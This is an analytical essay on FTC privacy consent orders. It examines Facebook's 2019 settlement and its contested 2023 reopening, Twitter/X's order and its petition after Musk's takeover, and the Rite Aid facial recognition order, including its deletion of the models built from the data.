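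The order gives the committee's members some protection from Zuckerberg. Facebook had to amend its corporate charter to require two-thirds of the shareholders' voting power to remove a member from the board for good-faith work on privacy. The same threshold applies to removing a member for another reason in order to get around the rule. The order's text requires this shareholder vote, although the FTC announced that only a supermajority of the board could remove members. Zuckerberg controlled nearly 60% of the votes in 2019, according to Chopra, so he would have needed roughly another 7% of the total, or about a sixth of the votes he did not control.

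This obstacle is real but modest, and it doesn't guarantee that a member will be re-elected. Chopra pointed out that Zuckerberg's votes decide elections to the board. Zuckerberg could therefore vote against keeping a troublesome director when the term ended. He could not install a replacement on his own, because the order lets the board nominate only people recommended by another committee of independent directors. But he also helps elect that committee's members.

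Chopra called the privacy committee "largely powerless" because it cannot veto a product or any other management decision. But the committee must approve the appointment of the employees who run the privacy program, whom the order calls designated compliance officers. Only a majority of the committee can remove them from that role, so Zuckerberg cannot do so himself. The committee must also approve the hiring or removal of the assessor. These powers make it harder to punish someone for reporting problems, but they do not require anyone to act on those reports.

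Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the privacy program complies with the order "in all material respects", and that Facebook has corrected or disclosed to the FTC any material noncompliance with the program's requirements that it knows of. He makes a similar certification about the whole order every year. The compliance officers certify too. According to the FTC, a false certification exposes the person who signed it to civil and criminal penalties.

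The order limits what Zuckerberg has to know before he signs the certification. He may rely on his personal knowledge, on statements from the staff who run the program, and on summaries of the product reviews and incident reports. If his staff wrongly tell him that the program is working and he knows nothing to the contrary, his certification is honest even if the program is failing. But he must receive the summaries, which makes it harder for him to claim that nobody told him about a problem. Chopra compared the certification unfavourably with those that executives sign for company accounts, which refer to an established accounting standard, whereas privacy programs have no equivalent standard.

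### Product reviews and the assessor

Before Facebook launches any new or modified product, service or practice, it must review the privacy risks and record its decision. If the risk is material, for example because the product is for minors or uses health data, Facebook must also write a fuller report. The report describes what data the product will collect, how Facebook will tell users, and which safeguards apply. It must also list any safeguards that Facebook knew about but did not adopt, and explain why it rejected each one. The compliance officers send these reports to Zuckerberg and the assessor every quarter, and the FTC can ask for copies.

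The order sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. Chopra gave the example of Facebook's plan to combine Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram. The company would have to document the risks and describe its process for getting users' consent, "if any," but it would not have to ask for consent or reduce the risks to any particular level. He likened the approach to ordering carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts and then decide whether to install them.

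I think a written record of rejected safeguards is worth more than this comparison suggests, because it gives investigators direct evidence of what the company knew.

 It does little for users, though, until an investigator reads it.

The clauses on outside developers are stricter. Every developer must certify each year that it follows Facebook's rules and state why it needs each type of data, and Facebook must cut off access to any data the developer fails to justify. When a developer breaks the rules, Facebook must base its response "solely" on the seriousness of the violation, the developer's malice or record, and the law. This requirement forbids the favouritism in Count 4. But the order keeps the 2012 exception for service providers, which Facebook had used to defend sharing data with device makers.

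Facebook still selects its assessor, but an FTC official must approve the choice for each assessment, and the Justice Department has the same right. The FTC's announcement claimed that the agency can also remove the assessor. The order has no clause for dismissing an assessor partway through a two-year period, so in practice the FTC can only refuse approval for the next one.

The order bans the kind of review that PwC had carried out. No finding may rely primarily on managers' assertions. The assessor must test each part of the program, identify gaps and weaknesses, name the evidence examined and explain why it is sufficient. Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor, a duty that would have covered its uneven treatment of developers. Chopra objected that the assessor had no benchmark for an "effective" program. The criticism is fair, but an assessor who must look for gaps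 can find many without a benchmark.

### The size of the penalty

The $5 billion penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion, and nearly a quarter of its after-tax profit that year. The previous record for a civil penalty in an FTC case was $168 million. Yet Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked, as MIT Technology Review noted, which suggests that investors had feared something worse.

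The FTC based its calculation on about 900 million views of Facebook pages that contained allegedly deceptive statements, treating each view as one violation. The Justice Department compared the result with two penalties that courts had imposed after contested cases.

| Case | Penalty | Violations counted | Penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $5 billion | About 900 million | $5.56 |
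| Dish Network | $168 million | 66 million | $2.54 |
| Reader's Digest | $1.75 million | 17,940,521 | $0.10 |

The maximum legal penalty at the time was $42,530 per violation. Multiplying that by 900 million gives about $38 trillion, nearly 700 times Facebook's annual revenue.

Chopra preferred to compare the penalty with what Facebook had gained by breaking the order. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 for violating its own FTC order, more than five times the $4 million the agency estimated it had earned from the violation. At the same ratio, a $5 billion penalty would match illegal gains of about $900 million. Chopra believed that Facebook's gains alone were probably well above $5 billion, because honest settings would have led many users to withhold data that attracted developers and advertisers. He did not publish a calculation, but noted that the commissioners who supported the settlement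 had not cited one either.

Facebook argued that the penalty was "orders of magnitude" more than the FTC could have won at trial, and the government seemed to accept that it would probably not have done better. A later state case casts some doubt on this. In September 2026 a jury found that Meta had wilfully lied on 26 occasions about subjects including data privacy and its investigation of app developers after Cambridge Analytica, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The next month a judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion, five times the federal settlement, as Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reported. The comparison is limited because New Mexico sued under different law and its case also covered hate speech and misinformation.

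### The commissioners' disagreement

The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. Chairman Joe Simons, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson voted for it, and Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter dissented.

The majority's case rested heavily on the limits of the agency's power. Simons called the penalty "all the more remarkable given the FTC's limited authority", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Historic Facebook Settlement Criticized for Ineffectiveness; FTC Calls For Federal Privacy Law* (2019). In *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, Wilson (2019) acknowledged that the FTC could not remove Zuckerberg from his job and could only put "speed bumps" in his way, by making him and others consider privacy risks and take responsibility for their decisions. She argued that an order's terms must legally relate to the violations in the complaint, so Congress should decide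 how much data companies may collect, rather than the FTC through an enforcement case.

Chopra thought the violations followed from Facebook's business of targeting advertisements with personal data, so an order that did not change that business would not prevent more of them. He argued that the FTC could have gotten tougher terms by reopening the 2012 order, adding limits on data collection, and defending the result in a court of appeals, which would have given its decision substantial deference. He would also have supported suing Facebook for penalties or for its illegal gains if it failed to cooperate with a longer investigation. Slaughter wanted to sue both Facebook and Zuckerberg. She doubted that the settlement would deter further violations and complained that the public would learn little about Facebook's practices.

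Whether the majority made a good bargain depends on what the FTC could have won by other means, and how soon. The FTC Act lets the agency revise an order in the public interest, as Chopra argued, but when the FTC tried to do this in 2023, Meta delayed it for years in court. The settlement put a stronger assessor and the incident reports in place by 2020, and a contested order would probably have taken much longer.

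### The release of past claims

In return for the penalty and the new terms, the government released every claim that Facebook, its officers or its directors had broken the 2012 order before June 12, 2019, including violations it had not discovered. For other violations of Section 5 before that date, it released only consumer-protection claims that the FTC already knew about.

Chopra could not find another FTC order with such a broad release. He objected that it rewarded Facebook for keeping quiet about any breaches that investigators had missed. He also worried that the "known" claims might include violations of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law on data from children under 13, because breaking COPPA's rules also violates the FTC Act. The agreement did not list the claims, so the public could not check.

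The government later told the court that it knew of no other violations it could have pursued. If so, it gave up little by releasing known claims, but the objection about undiscovered breaches of the order remains. Chopra suggested a simple remedy, requiring Facebook to attest before it received the release that it knew of no further violations.

Chopra objected most to the protection for individuals. FTC orders bind a company's officers and directors even when the text does not name them, and courts have held executives personally liable for ignoring violations. The majority commissioners cited no sworn testimony from Zuckerberg or any other Facebook director. Chopra contrasted this with the agency's treatment of small firms, whose executives it routinely questions and charges.

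The release bound only the government, so Facebook's shareholders could still sue the directors. They brought a derivative suit in Delaware's Court of Chancery, suing on the company's behalf, with any money recovered normally going to the company. They argued that Zuckerberg and other current and former directors had failed to make Facebook obey the 2012 order and should reimburse the company for the penalty and related costs. The trial began in July 2025, and the parties settled almost immediately. Neither the FTC's case nor the shareholders' suit produced a ruling on whether the directors had done their duty.

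### The court's approval

Judge Timothy Kelly approved the settlement on April 23, 2020. He called Facebook's alleged conduct "stunning" and suggested that the country's privacy laws might be inadequate, but left that problem to Congress (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020).

Kelly had to decide whether both sides had validly consented, whether the settlement was fair, adequate, reasonable and appropriate, and whether it was consistent with the public interest. This standard strongly favours approval. A judge may not assume that the defendant broke the law, because nobody has proved it, and so may not compare the settlement with the remedies the government would get if it won at trial. Kelly quoted an earlier decision under which a court should accept an agreement unless it "make[s] a mockery of judicial power".

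Several outside groups asked Judge Kelly to reject the deal. The privacy group EPIC thought the penalty was too low and suggested that the government should have forced Facebook to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Others wanted more protection for children. Kelly replied that he might have chosen different remedies after a trial, but that the executive branch decides how to enforce the law. He also rejected the argument that the settlement's release of claims harmed people who had complained to the FTC about Facebook, because they had never had a right to enforce Section 5 or the 2012 order and could still file new complaints.

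He found the penalty significant "by any measure", and thought the new terms addressed the lack of transparency and accountability behind the alleged violations. He also found they set out Facebook's duties precisely, with defined terms and deadlines. That precision would help the government if Facebook argued that the order was too vague to enforce, as LabMD had argued about its own order. Otherwise, his approval is only weak evidence that the settlement was good, since he would have had to approve many worse ones.

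### The 2023 proposal

In May 2023 the FTC ordered Meta to show cause why the agency should not tighten the order again. The assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy program, and the FTC concluded that their breadth and significance created substantial risks to the public. The document the FTC published was heavily redacted, according to JD Supra, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the problems were. But the assessor's findings gave the agency a basis to act, which PwC's clean reports had not.

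The FTC also alleged that Facebook had broken a 2018 promise to cut off an app's access to the data of anyone who had not used the app for 90 days. Some apps, it said, kept the access until mid-2020. It further alleged that from late 2017 to mid-2019 Facebook told parents that children using Messenger Kids, a messaging app, could talk only to contacts their parents had approved, when some children could talk to unapproved people in group chats and group video calls. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, Meta answered that it had quickly found and fixed the coding errors responsible and had told the FTC and users about them.

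The 2019 release probably ruled out a penalty for breaching the 2012 order for most of the Messenger Kids conduct, because nearly all of it took place before June 12, 2019. That may help explain why the FTC proposed new terms instead of asking for money.

| Subject | Order in force since 2020 | FTC's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Data from users under 18 | A written report on the risks of any product directed to minors | Meta could use the data only to provide its services or for security, and could never profit from it, even after the user turned 18 |
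| New products | Meta reviews the risks itself before launch | No launch of a new or modified product or feature until the assessor confirms in writing that the privacy program has no material gaps |
| Facial recognition | Consent for some users, and for uses that go materially beyond what Meta had disclosed | Consent for any future use |
| Companies Meta buys | The order applies to companies Meta controls | Meta would also have to honour the privacy promises those companies had made |
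| Reports to the FTC | Misuse of data by outside developers | Meta's violations of its own commitments as well |

The clause on new products would be the most powerful in practice. The assessor had already found gaps, and once the clause took effect, Meta could not have changed any feature until it had closed them. The clause would let the assessor stop a launch as well as report problems. It would also give Meta a much stronger reason to choose a lenient assessor, so the FTC's right to approve the choice would matter more. An order against an AI developer could likewise require an outside reviewer's written confirmation before the developer releases a model.

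The ban on profiting from minors' data has a weaker connection to the alleged violations. All three commissioners in office voted to issue the proposal, but one, Alvaro Bedoya, questioned whether this ban was sufficiently related to the violations or to the earlier orders. The law firm Kelley Drye reported his reservations in *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* and called the proposed order "extraordinary". Wilson had made a similar point about relevance in 2019. The ban goes well beyond fixing a fault in group chats, and the FTC would have to justify it mainly on public-interest grounds.

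### Meta's challenges

Meta has challenged the proceeding, arguing that the FTC has no authority to reopen a court-approved settlement and that the agency's method of deciding cases is unconstitutional.

Meta sued in November 2023, arguing that the FTC's structure and its power to decide cases it brings itself were unconstitutional. In March 2024 Judge Randolph Moss refused to pause the FTC's proceeding during the lawsuit. He found that Meta was unlikely to succeed, according to MediaPost's *Court Rejects Meta's Claim That FTC Hearings Violate Constitution*. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that he called Meta's claim of irreparable harm "exceedingly weak". He added that if the FTC was right that Meta was endangering users' privacy, the public had an interest in letting the case proceed. He nevertheless put the proceeding on hold for about a week while Meta appealed.

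Two days before Moss ruled, a three-judge appeals panel rejected another request from Meta in a separate case (Claims Journal, 2024). Privacy advocates welcomed Moss's decision as a significant victory (The Record, *Meta loses court bid seeking to stop FTC from reopening privacy order*). The FTC later renewed its request to dismiss the constitutional case, arguing that a recent Supreme Court ruling did not help Meta (Law360, *FTC Renews Bid To Toss Meta's Constitutionality Case*).

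Meta's challenge to the FTC's authority to reopen the order has fared better. A district court dismissed it, but an appeals court overturned the dismissal and sent the case back, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). Meta then renewed its motion to stop the FTC from reopening the order. In April 2026 the government replied that Meta had negotiated the settlement knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders, subject to later review by a court of appeals.

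Both sides can find support in the settlement's text. Meta can point out that the court kept jurisdiction over the "construction, modification, and enforcement" of its stipulated order, to which the FTC's order was attached. The attached order even includes a finding that "this Court" has jurisdiction, which is odd in an agency's own order. The government can point out that the attached order states that it becomes final when the FTC publishes it. Two of its clauses, on consent and on deleting data, also let Facebook ask for changes under Section 5(b) of the FTC Act, the provision the FTC is now using. Those clauses make little sense if the agency gave up its power to modify the order, so the government seems to have the better reading, though the appeals court's decision shows that Meta's argument is not hopeless.

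If Meta wins, the FTC could no longer rely on its own view of the public interest and would probably have to persuade a judge that circumstances had changed enough to justify each new term. The agency would also have a reason to keep future settlements out of court, but it needs a court to collect a civil penalty. Future settlements could avoid the problem if the court's order stated that the agency keeps its power to modify the attached FTC order.

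In November 2026, a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge in Washington that the court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The dispute was still unresolved more than three and a half years after the FTC proposed its changes. None of the changes had taken effect, and Meta remained subject to the terms it accepted in 2019.

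State governments have moved faster on minors. In December 2019, Chopra told a meeting of state attorneys general investigating Facebook that "the ball really is in your court" (Brody and Larson, 2019, *FTC Democrat Tells States*). He urged them to examine whether Facebook had broken its privacy promises in order to protect its dominance, but the states' largest settlement came from a different case. In August 2026, days into a trial over claims that Meta had hidden evidence that its apps were addictive, the company agreed to pay about $17 billion. It also agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day and to block them from its platforms between midnight and 6 a.m. (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion*). A federal judge approved the deal with 29 states after questioning the lawyers about its details (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal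 Over Social Media Harms*). The FTC's proposal would instead restrict what Meta can earn from minors' data.

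## Twitter's order after a change of owner

Elon Musk bought Twitter five months after the company agreed to its order. The company has since tried twice to end the order, first in court and then at the FTC. Meta is also fighting its order, but under the same chief executive who accepted it.

The FTC had issued an order against Twitter in March 2011, after hackers got into the company's internal systems. The agency charged Twitter with poor security, failing to honour users' privacy choices, and misrepresenting its safeguards. The order imposed no penalty, but it banned misleading statements about privacy and security and required a security program with an outside assessment every two years. EPIC notes that these duties were to last twenty years.

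### The 2022 settlement

From May 2013 to September 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, for example to recover a lost password. It then helped advertisers target particular people by matching those details against lists the advertisers had uploaded. More than 140 million users provided their details, according to EPIC's *FTC Penalizes Twitter for Deceptively Using User Data* (2022). The US Department of Justice also alleged that Twitter had falsely claimed to comply with the Privacy Shield frameworks, which governed transfers of personal data from the European Union and Switzerland.

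Twitter agreed in May 2022 to pay $150 million, a little over a dollar for each of those users. Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe* (2022) pointed out that the penalty depended on the 2011 order.

The FTC also replaced the 2011 terms with a longer order, whose text appears in X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026). The order banned advertising use of the security details Twitter already held. Twitter had to let people log in with a second proof of identity other than a phone number, set up a combined privacy and security program within 180 days, and report any unauthorised access to the personal data of 250 or more users within thirty days of discovering it. FTC staff could demand documents, sworn answers and testimony on fourteen days' notice.

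The rules on product reviews and assessors in Twitter's order closely follow those in Facebook's 2019 order. But the FTC left out the clauses that protect Facebook's compliance officers from its chief executive. Twitter had to put a "qualified employee" in charge of the program, but the order did not stop an owner from firing that person. A senior manager, not necessarily the chief executive, certifies compliance each year.

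The order covers a sale of the company. It binds Twitter's "successors and assigns", a phrase missing from one paragraph of the decree in Armour, which weakened the government's case there. Twitter must report within fourteen days any merger or similar change that could affect compliance. For the first five years, it must also give every new director and officer a copy of the order before they start, and get a signed acknowledgment. A buyer who joins the board therefore can't plausibly claim to be unaware of the order.

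### The takeover

Musk signed the agreement to buy Twitter on April 25, 2022, a month before the FTC issued the new order, and completed the purchase on October 27. He became the sole director that day, and the general counsel position became vacant. The chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer resigned on November 9, and the chief privacy officer resigned the next day. Twitter had until November 22 to put the new program in place.

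Within weeks of the purchase, half the employees had left or lost their jobs, according to the US Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023). At Musk's urging, the company rushed out a new version of a product and withdrew it within days, although the order required a risk assessment before any change to a product that used personal data. There were reports of site outages and problems with controls on who could see data.

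The FTC sent Twitter three demand letters in the five months before the purchase closed, one of them on the closing day. By July 2023 it had sent 17 more, about two a month, containing over 200 individual demands. (In its 2026 petition, the company at one point claims more than 200 letters, apparently confusing letters with demands.) The agency also questioned five former employees under oath and sought to question Musk.

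The departures alone justified many of these questions. A company that has just lost its heads of privacy, security and compliance may have stopped complying, and the FTC had missed Facebook's breach partly because it asked so little. A demand in December 2022 was less clearly justified. After Musk invited journalists to examine internal records about Twitter's past decisions to remove content, the FTC told the company to identify every journalist with access to its internal communications or files, explain the purpose of the access, and say who had approved it. The FTC's letter named four of the journalists.

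The FTC had a legitimate purpose for demanding the names of journalists, although X's petition claims that one is "difficult to conceive". Twitter's internal systems held users' private information, and outsiders' access to them was the problem that led to the 2011 order. The FTC needed to know who could see what, and for how long. It had less need to know why Musk had invited the journalists, and a government demand for journalists' names can intimidate people even when officials have a good reason for it.

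Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee accused the FTC of harassing Twitter. Lina Khan, who then chaired the agency, replied that the company had a history of lax privacy and security and that her staff were checking whether it was obeying its order. In a 2024 letter to the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, she gave an example of what the order had prevented. She wrote that Musk had told employees to give an outside journalist full access to Twitter's systems. Long-serving security employees worried that this could violate the order, so they had company staff operate the systems for the outsiders.

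Khan's account may be biased because she was defending her own agency. If it is right, the order changed what happened inside the company before any regulator stepped in. It gave employees a legal reason to resist an instruction from an owner who had just dismissed many of their colleagues. The order could have this effect only while people who knew it still worked there.

### The assessor's testimony

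In July 2022 Twitter hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) to do the first assessment under the new order. EY resigned in February 2023 without producing a report. David Roque, the partner in charge, later testified under oath, and X and the government each quoted the parts that helped their case. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (2023) sets out the passages each side quoted.

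X quoted Roque's testimony that he "felt as if the FTC was trying to influence the outcome" before the work had begun. He understood from conversations with FTC staff that they expected EY to find deficiencies. At a meeting in January 2023, they gave the firm a list of procedures to carry out and areas to examine, which he found unusual. When an FTC lawyer asked him to confirm that nobody from the agency had directed him to reach a particular conclusion, Roque answered that there had been suggestions of what the outcome should be.

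The government quoted his reasons for resigning, which were about X. EY had planned to start work on site in January 2023, but when it contacted X in December, X said it did not have the staff to help. EY asked again at least weekly, and in February X proposed a start date of March 15. The assessment period ended in late May, and Roque doubted that EY could test all the controls in time. Many controls no longer had an employee responsible for them. EY also needed an executive to confirm in writing that the company had described its program truthfully, and it was not sure X would have anyone able to do so.

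The two accounts are compatible, since Roque may well have felt pressure from the FTC and still resigned because X could not support the work. His testimony about the list of procedures is less damaging than X suggests, because Gray had urged the FTC to give assessors this kind of instruction in advance. Roque thought EY's job was to look at "processes and controls", not the specific incidents that FTC staff kept asking about. PwC had taken roughly the same approach with Facebook.

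Telling an assessor what to find is different from telling it which procedures to follow. If FTC staff hinted that a clean report would be unwelcome, they weakened evidence they would later need, because X could blame any critical finding on pressure from staff. Written instructions limited to procedures would have avoided much of the dispute. Because EY left, X had no tainted report to challenge, and it hired a new assessor, FTI Consulting, with the FTC's approval.

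### The court's refusal

In July 2023, X asked the federal court in San Francisco to end or change the order and stop the FTC from questioning Musk. Failing that, it asked for evidence from the FTC and a pause in enforcement while it obtained that evidence. X described the FTC's investigation as "tainted by bias" and the settlement as a "misfit consent order", as Fortune (2023) reported. Musk publicly called the agency's conduct a "shameful case of weaponization", according to Engadget's *Judge rejects X's attempt nullify its FTC privacy settlement*.

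X argued in its motion that the FTC's conduct since the takeover was a changed circumstance that made it unfair to keep enforcing the settlement. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson denied the whole motion on November 16, 2023, without deciding whether the FTC had behaved badly.

Hixson based his reasoning on the settlement's structure, which, like that of Facebook's, consisted of two orders. The court's stipulated order imposed the penalty, gave the Justice Department a right to certain documents, and required Twitter to consent to the FTC changing its 2011 order. The FTC then issued the new order itself. Almost all the duties X disliked were in the FTC's order, and a judge can modify only the orders of his own court. Even if he "completely vaporized" the stipulated order, Hixson wrote, X would still have to obey the FTC's. When it settled, Twitter had given up its right to challenge the FTC's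 order in a court of appeals.

At the hearing, X changed its argument, saying that it wanted protection from being held in contempt over the FTC's order. Judge Hixson replied that he could enforce only the literal terms of the stipulated order. This reading helps X slightly, because most breaches would lead to a new lawsuit instead of a contempt hearing. He also saw no basis for blocking Musk's deposition, because his court was not supervising the FTC's enforcement of its own order.

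The ruling also bears on Meta's dispute with the FTC. Twitter's stipulated order has the same jurisdiction clause that Meta relies on, and Hixson read the clause as covering only the court's order. His decision doesn't bind the judges in Washington, but it directly interprets a nearly identical arrangement and favours the FTC.

### The 2026 petition

The order stayed in force through 2025, and FTI's second assessment period ended in May of that year. On May 15, 2026, X asked the FTC to set the order aside or end it by December 31, 2026, citing changed conditions and the public interest. The Justice Department had said X should have tried making such a request first.

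X's main argument is that the order was imposed on "a company that no longer exists". Twitter merged into X Corp. in March 2023, and its old board and the responsible executives had left. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Budington (2026) objected in *EFF and Allies* that a company should not escape its privacy duties by changing its name. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), three Democratic senators added that X had kept Twitter's users and their data, and that Musk knew in October 2022 what he was buying.

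X does not deny that the order binds it, but argues that the FTC should release it because its management has changed so completely. It cites a 1995 decision to set aside old orders against companies that had become part of DC Comics and its owner's publishing business. The argument is weak. The order expressly provides for successors, so a sale was hardly unforeseen, and the same reasoning would let most buyers escape an order by replacing the executives. The departures X lists as evidence of a fresh start also gave the FTC its reason to investigate.

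The outside assessment is better evidence. According to X Corp., FTI found that the company had maintained the required program from May 2023 to May 2025, and identified no material noncompliance. But the public version of the petition omits the results of the earlier assessment, which covered the layoffs. X asked the FTC to keep one of the petition's three exhibits entirely secret, and outsiders have to rely on the sentences X chose to quote.

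X also argues that later litigation has undermined the FTC's case. In January 2026 a California appeals court rejected a class action over the same use of phone numbers, holding that Twitter's privacy policy had clearly disclosed it. The state's supreme court has since agreed to review the case, though only on the question of who may sue, according to X. The appeals court's holding helps X, but the FTC was not a party, and its complaint was about what Twitter told people when it asked for their numbers. A sentence in a long privacy policy does not necessarily correct a misleading on-screen request.

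According to the petition, the order has cost X nearly $17 million since 2022. X's head of privacy, Joshua Harris, attributes $15.6 million of this to lawyers and assessors and $1 million to about 13,000 hours of staff time. Over four years, those hours equal the work of fewer than two full-time employees, which makes it hard to accept X's claim that the order diverts "critical engineering resources" from artificial intelligence at X and its sister companies, including xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. X's complaint about the money is more reasonable, although the senators observed that the amount is tiny compared with the $44 billion Musk paid for Twitter.

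The order has limited reach over those other companies. Its program and assessment duties cover businesses that X controls, but its definition of covered businesses does not mention a parent company or companies under common ownership. X would have to review the risks before giving users' private data to xAI. What xAI did with the data afterwards might fall outside the order, unless a court treated xAI as a successor or an "assign".

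The petition's free-speech argument is stronger than its argument about AI. X warns that a future Commission could punish the platform for the views it hosts by demanding documents, and the demand about journalists shows the risk is real. But the FTC could address this concern by narrowing its power to make such demands, for instance by barring questions about editorial decisions unless they concern access to personal data. X didn't propose that. Ending the order would also remove the assessments and incident reports, which have nothing to do with speech.

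The FTC (2026) invited public comments until July 2. Twelve states led by Iowa supported X, while privacy groups opposed it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026) wanted the FTC to reconsider the length and standard terms of all its consent orders. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, also thought the FTC had too much leverage over companies that settle, but asked it to write general rules for consent orders before deciding X's case. This would take longer but make it harder for the agency to favour a particular company.

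The California Business & Consumer Services Agency (2026) was mainly worried about favouritism, warning that ending the order would look like a "politically motivated pardon" for a firm connected to the Trump administration. Only two commissioners were in office when X filed its petition. Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC* explains that the U.S. Supreme Court ended the commissioners' independence from the president in June 2026. X complained that a hostile administration had used the order against it, but political control of the commission also allows an administration that favours X to lift the order.

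The FTC's 120-day statutory deadline expired in mid-September, but the agency does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026. Unless the FTC grants the petition, the order will run until at least May 2042, and X's next assessment will cover the two years to May 2027.

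## Two FTC orders on AI products: Rite Aid and Rytr

The Facebook and Twitter orders concerned personal data. In December 2023 the FTC settled a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain with more than 2,000 stores. The settlement terms also set out how the company must test an AI system before using it on customers. A year later the FTC banned Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, from offering a tool for writing customer reviews. The agency cancelled the ban a year after that, although Rytr had not asked it to.

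### Facial recognition in Rite Aid's stores

From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. Its staff built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people, using security footage, phone photos and sometimes pictures of driving licences. Rite Aid trained security employees to "push for as many enrollments as possible", according to the FTC's complaint (2023). Cameras photographed customers as they came in, and software from an outside vendor compared each face with the watchlist and gave possible matches a confidence score. If a score passed a threshold Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees got an alert on their phones.

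The alert usually showed both pictures and an instruction, but not the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a marginal one. For most people on the watchlist, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and told employees not to reveal it.

The FTC had no overall error rate to cite because Rite Aid never calculated one. Company policy required employees to record the outcome of every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they didn't do so for about two-thirds of alerts. The agency relied instead on alerts that looked implausible. During that period, over 5,000 alerts came from stores more than 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the watchlist. A few of these may have been correct, since some shoplifters travel, but one picture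 set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Another picture, which staff in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020, set off over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99% of them in the Los Angeles area. Those alerts made up nearly 5% of the system's total for the period.

Employees acted on many of the false alerts. They followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave and called the police. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another they called the police about a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture of someone employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

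The FTC alleged that the system affected some groups more than others, partly because of where Rite Aid installed it. About 80% of the chain's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. The alerts also seemed less reliable for some groups. They were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, or when the person on the watchlist had a typically feminine name. Low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. This evidence is indirect, since the race of the person in the picture can't be inferred from the neighbourhood's population, but Rite Aid had not kept the records needed for a better test.

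No court ruled on the allegations. When it settled, Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations and described the program as a limited pilot.

### The 2010 order

Rite Aid was already under a 2010 FTC order, which settled charges that it had misrepresented how well it protected personal information. The order required a security program, written records, checks on vendors and an outside assessment every two years. It counted a "biometric record" as personal information but did not require face matches to be correct. The FTC therefore charged the false matches as an unfair practice under Section 5, and cited the 2010 order only in a second count, about data security. Rite Aid had given personal information to more than 420 vendors since 2017, and had often checked their security in phone calls or meetings without keeping proper records.

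Outside assessors had noticed some of this. PwC, whose reports on Facebook had been clean, told Rite Aid by January 2020 that it was not consistently rechecking its vendors' security. Another assessor, Protiviti, repeated the warning two years later and added several more. These reports do not seem to have prompted the FTC's investigation. According to Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023), the agency began examining Rite Aid's compliance with the 2010 order in 2020, the same year Reuters published an investigation of the chain's facial recognition. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid stopped using the technology only after learning that press coverage was imminent.

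Rite Aid paid no fine for breaking the 2010 order, possibly because it had filed for bankruptcy two months before the settlement. The FTC also pleaded the breach as another unfair practice and asked the court for an injunction rather than penalties.

### Deleting the models

Judge Kelley Hodge entered the settlement in February 2024, and the FTC then reopened its 2010 order. As with Facebook and Twitter, the detailed duties are in an FTC order attached to the court's order. They last twenty years, and for the first five, Rite Aid may not use facial recognition in its stores or on its retail websites.

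Rite Aid also had to delete the photos and videos the system had collected, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. Without it, a company could delete the images and keep a system they helped to build. The FTC had already used the remedy against Everalbum, a photo app, and Perkins Coie's *FTC Signals Tough Line in First AI Discrimination Case Under Section 5* (2024) described it as becoming standard. EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023) supported deleting both the images and the system built from them.

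The remedy was weaker against Rite Aid's vendors, who had supplied the software and were not parties to the case. According to Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus*, Rite Aid had to tell outside companies to delete the material and demand written confirmation. Rite Aid could comply with the order even if a vendor refused. Government bodies were exempt, so police forces could keep any pictures they had received.

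Deletion probably did Rite Aid little harm, because it had already stopped using the system. The same remedy could harm an AI developer whose main asset is a model far more than a fine would, so a court might hesitate to order it if only a small part of the training data was tainted.

### What Rite Aid would have to test

If Rite Aid uses any automated biometric security or surveillance system, including facial recognition once the ban ends, it must run a monitoring program. It must write a risk assessment and test the system's accuracy before deployment, then repeat the tests at least once a year. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *Biased AI systems face the music*, the assessment must examine how the algorithms were developed, whether accuracy differs by race, sex, age or disability, who lives near the stores, and whether customers can avoid the system without losing access to services. Rite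 Aid must also set written standards for image quality, train operators every year and keep records of wrong matches.

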